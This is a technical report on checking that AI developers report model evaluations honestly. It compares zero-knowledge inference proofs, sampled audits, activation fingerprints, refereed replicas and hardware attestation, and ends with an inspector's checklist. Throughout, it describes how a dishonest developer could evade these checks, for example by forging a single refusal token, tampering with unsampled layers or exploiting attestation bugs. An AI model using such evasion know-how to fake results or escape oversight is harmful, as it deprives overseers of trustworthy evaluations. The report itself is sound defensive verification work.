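|---|---|
| 60 random prompts, all layers | 95% |
| 600 random prompts, a separate random tenth of the layers for each | 95% |
| 600 random prompts, the same random tenth for all | 10% |
| 600 random prompts, a tenth of the layers that the developer knew in advance | 0% |

Separate draws only match full proofs of fewer prompts, and they require a much larger commitment, because the developer must fix the numbers passing between all layers of all transcripts before the draw. For 5 million tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, that is about 1.6 trillion numbers, compared with 5 million tokens for the transcripts alone. In *Seal, Then Sample*, all the requests in one proof share a draw, so packing requests together carries the danger shown in the third row.

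*NanoZK* can also prioritise layers by Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions depend on a layer's weights. When half the layers were checked, choosing the highest-ranked ones covered 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than random selection, averaged over three models. This helps against accidental errors, but a dishonest developer can calculate the ranking and tamper with a low-ranked layer. An inspector without the weights cannot calculate the ranking and would have to get it from the developer.

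Sampling can favor some layers and still provide a guarantee if every layer has some minimum chance of selection. *TensorCommitments* (2026), a lighter checking method, uses such a rule with fresh randomness drawn after the commitment, so its bound holds even when the prover knows the selection policy. However, if a layer has a 10% chance of selection, even a complete check of that layer can catch tampering there at most 10% of the time.

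*NanoZK* warns that the prover must not learn the selection before committing, and recommends deriving it from a hash of the commitments. If the selection is small, the prover can still retry with new commitments until the selection misses a false layer. With one false layer and an audit that covers half the layers, this takes two attempts on average.

### Proving only some tokens or slices

A small change to a reply's tokens can also reverse a result. If the developer changes the first word of a refusal to "Sure", the honest model may well continue by complying. In a 500-token reply, only that token would break the decoding rule, and checking 60 random tokens would catch it 12% of the time.

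Song's design samples both tokens and computation, and its default guarantee covers only replies in which at least half the tokens or half the computation is wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of draws from 315 to 2,073 and increases the proving work about 6.6-fold. Errors below the threshold may still be caught, but not reliably. For example, with the 51 token checks in Song's outside-seed mode, three false tokens in a 500-token reply would go undetected about 74% of the time.

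A one-pass prover such as FlashProve can check every reply token in about the time it takes to check a sample, so there is little reason to sample tokens.

A developer may instead prove one chosen part of the model. Inference Labs announced DSperse, a framework for this kind of targeted verification, in its *Media Room* in September 2025. Proving one part can support a claim about that part, such as that a committed safety filter gave a certain verdict on a text the inspector can read. It is not enough for a claim about the whole model's reply, because if only the last few layers are proved, the developer can invent their input.

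### What a failed or missing proof should count as

One false answer in the sample is enough to discredit a run, but only if honest proofs do not fail. If numerical mismatches between the run and the proof caused 1% of honest transcripts to fail, an honest developer would have a 45% chance of at least one failure among 60 proofs. If the inspector tolerated two failures, an honest developer would pass 98% of the time, but the chance of catching a developer who falsified 5% of answers would fall from 95% to about 70%.

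Running the evaluation on the integer model avoids these mismatches as long as both sides use the same rounding rules. Virani points out that a prover with a different rounding convention can have its proof rejected even when its answer is reasonable. He requires one published standard for all provers.

Even when a proof design tolerates ordinary GPU arithmetic, the developer should rehearse on practice prompts before the real run. Song found that PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, rounds some partial sums more coarsely by default than the design's rules allow. On Qwen3-0.6B, this pushed 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows out of tolerance, with errors up to 31 times the permitted size. An honest developer with the wrong setting would fail almost every proof.

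After that, the inspector should treat a missing proof as invalid, even if the developer blames a crash. A real crash only causes a delay, because the transcript is fixed and the developer can retry the same proof before an agreed deadline, but retrying does not help if the transcript is false.

Song treats crashes and numerical failures separately for commercial services. A provider can announce a crash as a general outage without revealing anything about a user's request, but a numerical failure depends on the model's hidden computation. If one reply in a million failed that way, an attacker could learn something from about a million requests. Sixty proofs reveal far less, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold one of them.

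The inspector can count each unproved item against the developer in a full proof, but that penalty is far too small in a sample. A developer that falsified 250 answers would expect about three of them to appear in a sample of 60. If it refused to prove those three and lost only three points, it would keep the benefit of the other 247.

The penalty should instead reflect what the sample implies about the whole run. If all 60 proofs are valid, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 240 answers are false. If one proof is missing, that limit rises to about 380. In the refusal test with 4,800 reported refusals, subtracting the limit leaves about 4,560 if all 60 proofs are valid, which is above the threshold of 4,500, but only about 4,420 if one is missing.

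An honest developer needs two ways to avoid having a whole run rejected over one faulty item. Before the draw, it can declare which transcripts it cannot prove, for example because a value left its allowed range, and accept the unfavourable score for each. The draw then covers only the remaining transcripts. If a proof fails after the draw, the developer can offer to prove the entire run, which would show whether the failure was isolated.

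## Cheaper checks that are not full zero-knowledge proofs

Besides proving fewer transcripts, the developer and the inspector can replace the proof with a check that takes much less computation, if the inspector accepts an extra assumption. The inspector may have to trust a claim about how neural networks behave, the person who re-runs the model, or a chip maker's signature. Several of these checks also require someone other than the developer to hold the weights.

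### Opening a random path through the computation

Anchuri and colleagues check one thread of the computation instead of all of it:

1. After training, the developer commits to the weights.
2. For each reply, it runs the model and commits to all the activations in a hash tree.
3. The inspector sends a random number, which selects a path. The path starts at one number in the output layer, moves to one of the numbers that feed into it, and continues back to the prompt.
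4. For each point on the path, the developer reveals the activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
5. The inspector checks these values against the two commitments and recalculates every activation on the path.

Checking scattered activations would be simpler than checking a path, but less effective. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models, the differences usually appeared only in the later layers, so a different model would often pass a check in an early layer. A path always leads back to the prompt, which the developer cannot change.

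For Llama-2-7B on a consumer GPU, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. If zkLLM's text was 16 times as long, its proof took about 4,000 times as long per token. The cheaper method's proof is about 1.7 MB if the inspector already has the weights, and about 3.4 MB if the inspector has only a commitment to them, because the proof must then include the opened weights.

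The method relies on separability instead of cryptographic soundness. Separability means that if two models give sufficiently different outputs for a prompt, their activations must also differ in many places. If this property fails with probability at most ε₁, and the random path misses such a difference with probability at most ε₂, then a developer that runs the wrong model goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

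Both probabilities have to come from experiments. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version on 25 texts. The average difference in activations rose from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last. They also tried to forge activations for the chat version by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. Across 3.5 million paths, the forgeries never came closer than 0.37 to the true values. However, the inspector checks only whether each layer follows from the one before, so a forgery could pass without resembling the true computation.

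The experiments give the strongest evidence that the method can detect a developer running a different model. This threat is realistic after release, since Anchuri and colleagues cite a cost of under $200 to strip the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model. They leave open whether the method can stop a developer that invents a reply and alters as few activations as possible, which is what someone faking an evaluation would do. A path checks one activation per layer, so if only one activation in a layer of 4,096 is altered, the path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it.

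Checking more paths would improve detection but reveal more of the model's weights. To catch one altered number with 95% probability, the inspector must check 95% of the numbers in the altered layer, and each check reveals the weights used to compute that number. Since the inspector does not know which layer was altered, it would have to check every layer this way and would learn about 95% of the weights.

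Opening even one path per reply reveals too much over a whole run. Each path opens about 786,000 activations. If it also opens that many weights, it exposes 0.01% of a 7-billion-parameter model, and 5,000 replies would expose roughly 40%. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge instead of revealing it. They expect this to be faster than proving the whole model, but have not built it.

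### Re-running the model

If someone the inspector trusts is allowed to hold the weights, that person can run the model again and process each finished transcript in one prefill pass. For the 5,000-prompt run on Llama 4 Maverick, this takes about 11 GPU-minutes, compared with 12.9 GPU-hours for FlashProve. Re-running also works at any length the model supports, including long agent transcripts that are too long for current provers.

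Honest runs can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to one prompt over 1,000 greedy runs. A check that required an identical reply would reject honest developers, so most methods allow differences within a tolerance.

**Activation fingerprints.** *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record the 128 largest activations in the last layer for every 32 new tokens, because large activations change least with rounding. The provider stores each set as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 20 MB for 5,000 replies of 500 tokens. The checker re-runs the model, finds its own largest activations and compares them with the polynomial's values. Checking a reply can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. In tests on thousands of replies, the method accepted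 every honest run and rejected every run with a different model, a hidden system prompt or lower precision.

A fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that it generated it. A developer could write a refusal by hand, run the committed model over it once and submit a genuine fingerprint, so fingerprints alone don't protect an evaluation against invented answers. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a provider that generates text with a smaller model and uses the large one only for prefill.

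**Token checks.** Karvonen and colleagues check the provider's choice of tokens directly. The provider and the checker share a random seed, which determines the noise that the sampling rule adds to each token's score. The checker computes the scores in one pass, adds the same noise and sees which token should have been chosen, while the provider does no extra work. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ, usually only two or three tokens are plausible.

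This check detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when honest providers used different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the variation between A100s and H200s partly hid an increase in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which makes word choice more random.

The standard test caps the size of each mismatch and averages the mismatches over many tokens. This detects a fault that affects every reply, but one forged word at the start of a refusal would barely change the average. For an evaluation, the checker should also examine each large mismatch separately. Better still, the two sides can use identical hardware and software, or an integer model, and require an exact match.

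*VeriLLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for networks of computers whose operators do not trust each other. It splits the model into blocks of layers and gives each block to a group of machines. A random draw picks one machine in the group to run the block and several to verify it. The verifiers recompute the block in one pass and commit to their results. They must then reveal randomly chosen values, which exposes any verifier that skipped the work. Verifiers also compare the final activations with the claimed tokens, a check that TOPLOC lacks.

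The headline overhead is about 1% of inference. For the test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues give both 0.78% and 3.5%. The higher figure matches their timings of 33 milliseconds for the re-run and 15 for the blockchain, out of a total of 1.37 seconds. Each extra verifier adds its own re-run. The overhead would also be a larger share of an evaluation run, because batching makes generation more efficient relative to prefill.

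VeriLLM's security claim requires only one honest verifier, but its verifiers ordinarily decide by majority vote. If a lone honest verifier is outvoted, it has to submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error. The timings above do not include this proof, which could require much of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

### Two replicas and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid voting altogether. At least two parties run the same program. If their results agree, the client accepts them. If not, a referee settles the dispute:

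1. Each party sends hashes of its intermediate results.
2. The referee finds the first operation where the parties had the same inputs but got different outputs.
3. It recomputes that one operation and rejects whoever was wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. An honest party always wins any dispute, but if all the parties are dishonest and agree on a false answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts that answer.

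Honest parties must get bit-for-bit identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order. With these programs, a Llama model with about a billion parameters takes around 60% longer to run. Two replicas would therefore take about 3.2 times as much computation as one ordinary run, which is within the range of 2 to 10 that they give for the whole method.

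Every replica needs the full weights. The referee also receives the inputs to the disputed operation, which may include a weight matrix. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the large MLP matrices contains about 0.4% of the model's weights.

### Checks built on private inference

Private inference lets a user send a prompt to a server that cannot read it. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses this secrecy to hide three test tokens in the prompt. The user inserts them at random positions and blocks attention between them and the real prompt. A trusted party has already computed the model's correct scores for many such triples. If the server returns matching scores, it probably ran the right model. With the right model, GPU variation changed the scores by at most 11 on the paper's distance measure, while one further training step changed them by at least 471.

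A server can still cheat by skipping some of the real tokens. If it leaves out one token at random from a 128-token prompt, it keeps all three test tokens 98% of the time. The paper's second protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the real tokens, and a small network identifies the pattern from the output with about 99% accuracy at each position. If the errors were independent, an honest server would still fail at least once on 72% of 128-token prompts, so the user would have to tolerate a few errors.

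The second protocol took 22 seconds to produce one token from Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. It remained 15 to 17 times faster for replies of up to 100 tokens, but both methods repeated the whole computation for every token. A prover that ran at zkLLM's speed but handled the whole reply in one pass would need about 370 seconds for 100 tokens, whereas the second protocol's private inference took 2,260 seconds. The second protocol is therefore faster than such a prover only for very short replies.

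The tested version divides the work between two servers, and the prompt stays secret only if they do not combine their data. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a system that relies on the same assumption but runs 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, the private-inference system behind the 22-second result. At that ratio, Llama-2-7B would take about two seconds per token. The user checks the answer with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

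Both methods assume public weights and hide the prompt, whereas an evaluation of a secret model has to hide the weights. A regulator could still use them to test an open model without showing the questions to the company that hosts it.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware then signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program. An evaluation could use it as follows:

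1. The developer and the inspector agree on a program that checks the weights against the commitment, runs the prompts and signs the transcripts. They record its fingerprint.
2. The developer loads its encrypted weights and starts the program in the protected area.
3. The inspector checks that the certificate carries the chip maker's signature and the agreed fingerprint.
4. The inspector checks the signature on each transcript and scores the replies.

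The model runs normally and there is no proof to compute, so it should be nearly as fast as ordinary inference. The weights stay with the developer. Long transcripts and sampled replies need no special treatment.

In return, the inspector has to trust the hardware. Song lists three things to trust: the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. Physical security matters more in an evaluation than in ordinary cloud computing, because the developer has a reason to cheat and owns the machine, so it can open the case and probe the hardware for as long as it likes. If it extracted a signing key, it could issue certificates for runs that never happened.

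A certificate also does not establish whether the program is safe. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that sell attested inference. At Phala, the breached server ran in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but the attested software's function for updating the model's weights could also run code sent to it. NEAR had not set a password for that function, and a second bug let an attacker reach it from outside in November 2026. A developer could exploit a similar flaw to replace replies during an evaluation, and the certificate would still match the agreed program.

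Outside reviewers have missed such flaws. Volunteers had noticed months earlier that the NEAR function had no password, but they did not realize it could run code. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software. An evaluation program would be easier to audit because it can be much smaller than a commercial service and needs no network connection.

### What works between rival states

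If the inspector works for a rival state and the developer will not let the weights out of its control, a full zero-knowledge proof still works, and so does a proof of a random sample, within the prover's limit on text length. Path openings would work only if someone built the version that hides the opened values and found a way to catch small alterations.

Attestation also keeps the weights private, but the chip maker may be subject to the laws of the developer's country. The inspector would have to trust that no government had obtained the signing keys and that nobody had tampered with the machine.

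TOPLOC, token checks and VeriLLM all need a neutral site or a jointly trusted machine. Both states could inspect the machine, keep it off any network and guard the room. The developer would load the weights, and the machine would check them against the commitment, re-run the transcripts and report only which ones failed. Both sides would then watch the storage being destroyed. The developer fears that the machine will secretly copy the weights, while the inspector fears that it will falsely report a pass. A very short output limits the risk of copying, but only a thorough inspection of the machine addresses the risk of a false pass.

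The machine could be a server with four 80 GB GPUs, since FlashProve's version of Maverick takes up 232 GB. A referee could use an even smaller machine, but the method still needs one honest replica, and a rival has no reason to expect one if the developer controls all the replicas. A shared site would also make attestation more credible, because guards from both states could stop the developer from opening the machine.

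The table compares the methods. The measurements come from different models and hardware, so only large differences in cost are meaningful.

| Method | Measured cost | Who or what must be trusted | Who sees the weights | Use between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 72 to 94 times prefill | The cryptography and the checking software | Developer only | Yes, up to 1,024 tokens |
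| Random path openings | 5.8 ms to commit, 3.4 MB per path | Separability | Inspector sees about 0.01% of a 7B model per path | Not in the current form |
| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus one prefill pass | Whoever re-runs the model | Whoever re-runs the model | On a neutral machine, with token checks added |
| Token checks with a shared seed | One prefill pass | Whoever re-runs the model | Whoever re-runs the model | On a neutral machine |
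| VeriLLM | 0.78% or 3.5% of inference on a 7B model | At least one verifier | Each verifier sees its own layers | On neutral machines |
| Refereed replicas (Verde) | 2 to 10 times the original run | At least one replica, and the referee | Every replica, and the referee in part | Only with an independent replica at a neutral site |
| Private inference with hidden test tokens | 22 s per token on Llama-2-7B | Two servers that do not collude, and whoever computes the reference scores | Everyone | No, requires public weights |
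| Hardware attestation | Ordinary inference, with no proof to compute | Chip maker, program and physical security | Developer only | If both sides trust the chip and guard the machine |

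## Checking the proofs and trusting the verifier

FlashProve's files for a full proof of the 5,000-prompt run total about 94 GB, or 18.78 MB per transcript. They fit on an ordinary drive and take about 13 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. According to Pogorelec, checking one proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread. Because the extra threads save only four seconds, the inspector can get through the proofs faster by running many single-threaded checks in parallel.

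| How the inspector runs the checks | All 5,000 proofs | A sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time on one thread | 29 hours | 21 minutes |
| One at a time on 24 threads | 24 hours | 17 minutes |
| 24 at a time, one thread each | 73 minutes | 1 minute |

The last row assumes that the machine has enough memory for 24 checks and that they do not slow each other down. The real total might be lower. 孙 reports that all the requests in a batch share the data used to check the weight commitment, so an inspector who receives whole batches might need to store and check that data only once per batch.

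Checking the proofs takes longer than rerunning the model, which would take about 11 GPU-minutes, but the inspector can check them without the weights or a GPU.

Checking times for other systems differ widely. A VerInf proof takes 17.7 hours to check on 20 cores, so checking 5,000 of them one after another would take ten years. For Llama-2-7B, 5,000 zkLLM proofs would take about 3.3 hours to check and less than 1 GB to store.

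### Merging thousands of proofs into one

Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the developer can prove that it was done correctly. Cryptographers call this recursion. For the 5,000 transcripts, it could work as follows:

1. For each transcript, the developer makes a second proof, which shows that the verifier program accepts the first one.
2. It merges the second proofs in pairs. Each merged proof shows that the two before it were valid.
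3. After 13 rounds and 4,999 merges, one proof remains. The inspector checks it against the weight commitment and a hash of the transcript file.

The inspector still needs the transcripts for grading, but they take up only about 20 MB.

If the first step only required proving the hashing of an 18.78 MB file, it would take about 0.8 seconds at Sable's speed, compared with the 9.3 seconds FlashProve needs to prove a request in a batch. But an ordinary processor core can hash a file of that size in well under a second, so most of the 21-second check must be other arithmetic. If the core executes 3 billion instructions per second, the check takes about 63 billion instructions. Even a zkVM that could prove a billion instructions per second would need about a minute for each check, several times as long as making the original proof. Aggregation would therefore need a circuit designed for FlashProve's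 verifier, or a verifier designed for recursion.

Wang's ZK-DeepSeek uses recursion with two elliptic curves called Tick and Tock. Each curve's proof system can efficiently check proofs made with the other. Tick handles the larger circuits, and Tock checks Tick's proof and wraps it in a compact proof. Alternating between them lets the developer keep merging proofs without slowing the final check. ZKTorch also merges the proofs of a model's parts, and South and colleagues described an aggregation circuit for evaluation results. None of these projects has merged proofs of thousands of complete replies from a frontier-sized model.

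Merging with elliptic curves would also give up one of FlashProve's advantages. Razzaq reports that, according to Anthropic, the hash-based design resists attacks by quantum computers, which could break elliptic-curve proofs.

Aggregation saves a single inspector about an hour of checking and 94 GB of storage, which hardly justifies having to audit the extra software. It makes more sense if dozens of governments or the general public want to check the same run.

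### Security levels over a whole run

FlashProve aims for 128-bit security and Attestable claims 100 bits, so forging a FlashProve proof should take about 270 million times as many steps as forging an Attestable one.

Suppose a dishonest developer uses 100,000 GPUs for a year, and each GPU tries 10 billion sets of random questions per second. That makes about 3 × 10²² attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the developer's chance of at least one success is about one in 40 million. With a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt, it is about one in 10¹⁶.

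The developer gains little from having 5,000 proofs to attack. Dividing the same number of attempts among them does not raise its chance of forging at least one. Making that many attempts on every proof raises the chance by a factor of at most 5,000, but also takes 5,000 times the hardware. That factor reduces security by at most 12.3 bits, from 128 bits to about 116 or from 100 bits to about 88.

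Either level is enough for an evaluation if the stated figure is correct. The inspector should ask whether the designers proved the figure or relied on an unproved property of the encoding, because such assumptions can justify fewer random checks. A software bug is a greater danger than a false proof passing by chance, since a bug that lets one false proof pass will often let the developer pass as many as it wants.

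### Mistakes that ordinary tests miss

Researchers have found soundness flaws in deployed proof systems. One common flaw is a missing circuit constraint. For example, if a programmer forgets the range check on a rounding step, every honest proof still passes, so tests with honest data don't detect the flaw.

One remedy is to prove mathematically that the constraints allow only the right answer. Axiom, a company that works on zero-knowledge software, did this for circuits that compute two standard hash functions, Keccak and SHA-2. An AI agent wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a relatively small program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The result still depends on the software that translated the circuits into Lean.

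A protocol can also be unsound even if the code follows it exactly. The hash that produces the random questions has to cover the public statement as well as the prover's messages. If a designer leaves the reply out of the hash to save work, the developer may be able to see the questions first and then choose a false reply to suit them. Finding this kind of mistake requires a proof about the protocol as well as a review of the code.

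Specifications can be wrong as well. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a bug in a zkVM made by Succinct. Succinct and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify circuits for 62 processor instructions. The official standard requires one jump instruction to set the last binary digit of its target address to zero, but the circuit skipped this step. The Lean theorem was true, but it assumed that the address was already a multiple of four, so it did not cover the faulty case. A standard test suite exposed the error.

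That bug made the zkVM reject some valid programs. Gunton expects it to have little practical effect because compilers rarely produce such addresses. A similar mismatch in an evaluation could be more serious. If the circuit rounded a number or chose an expert differently from the agreed model, the inspector would receive valid proofs about a slightly different model.

Reservoir's *sp1 clean native* describes another set of Lean proofs for the same zkVM. The set includes a check that the constraints in Lean exactly match those the running code produces. It also proves completeness, meaning that the circuit accepts every correct input, whereas the earlier theorems covered only soundness.

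### What FlashProve's machine-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. The release includes two verifiers. One is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It runs slowly, so it serves as a reference. The other, a fast C++ program for everyday use, gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof.

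Those tests cannot rule out a false proof that only the C++ program accepts. The inspector can reduce this risk by running the Lean verifier on a random sample of the proofs, drawn after the developer has handed them all over.

Pogorelec reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the Anthropic team does not promise that they match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper, and the team provides an interactive viewer to help.

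This reading is harder than it may seem. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, describes using Anthropic's model to verify VEIL, a method that makes hash-based proofs zero-knowledge with only about 3% more work for the prover. The verification, done in Lean, took one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper, instead of the usual ten. It also exposed an error in that paper, which had claimed that one protocol hid its secrets perfectly when it hid them almost perfectly, though the difference didn't matter in practice.

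The theorem statements and definitions caused more trouble than the proofs. Claude sometimes swapped "for every" and "there exists", which can change what a theorem guarantees. It also defined cheating provers that knew less than a real cheat would. Lean would accept a correct proof that these weaker provers fail, but the theorem would not protect an inspector from a real cheat. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and leave only the proofs to the AI. For a full cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to read a thousand lines of definitions.

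Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about software in general. They argue that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that writing the model and specification correctly has become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

Formal proofs can close the gap between protocol and code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol library down to its unmodified machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour. The same approach could connect FlashProve's C++ verifier to its soundness theorem, though people would still have to review the trusted specifications and definitions.

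Lean's kernel can have bugs too. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says AI agents are very good at finding them and cites two August 2026 reports on kernel flaws. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and the command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them. One, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency and can check Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Rechecking FlashProve's theorems this way should therefore take much less work than reading them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also advises running further tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

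### Systems that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders can see the gaps in FlashProve because Anthropic published the protocol, the code and the Lean proofs. They can't examine Attestable's 100-bit claim in the same way. In August 2026, noze found that the missing details included the size of the finite field and the amount of "grinding", a small puzzle the prover must solve before it gets its questions, which makes private retries take more computation.

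An inspector also needs the verifier's source code. A compiled program from the developer could contain a hidden rule that accepts certain false proofs, and testing would be unlikely to trigger it.

Some proof systems also require a trusted setup, in which one or more people generate public parameters from secret random numbers before anyone makes a proof. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Wang notes that Groth16, an older proof system, needs a new setup for every circuit. Hash-based systems such as FlashProve don't require a trusted setup.

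### A checklist for the inspector

Before the run:

1. Put the weight commitment, architecture, integer conversion, decoding policy and scoring rule in writing.
2. Get the protocol, its security analysis and the verifier's source code. Compile the verifier on a machine that the developer does not control.
3. Read the Lean theorem statements, definitions, axioms and assumptions. Confirm that the running verifier uses the same parameters, and recheck the Lean proofs with several kernels.
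4. Test the verifier with bad inputs: change one token of a reply, swap two proofs, substitute another commitment and cut a file short. It should reject all of them. Include false witnesses, such as an out-of-range remainder, if the prover's code is available.
5. If the system needs a trusted setup, find out who took part and make sure that at least one participant was independent of the developer.

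After the run:

6. Check the supporting proofs for the weight commitment once, then confirm that every transcript proof uses that commitment.
7. Match each of the 5,000 prompts to exactly one transcript and one proof, and confirm the random seed if the model sampled its replies.
8. Make sure that each proof covers every token of the reply. FlashProve's default mode certifies only one. Check separately that each reply ended according to the stopping rule.
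9. Run the fast verifier on every proof and the reference verifier on a random sample. If they disagree, suspend the result until someone finds the cause.
10. Apply the agreed penalty for missing or invalid proofs, and only then calculate the score.
11. Keep the transcripts, proofs, commitment and exact verifier source, so that others can repeat the check or revisit the result if someone later finds a flaw.
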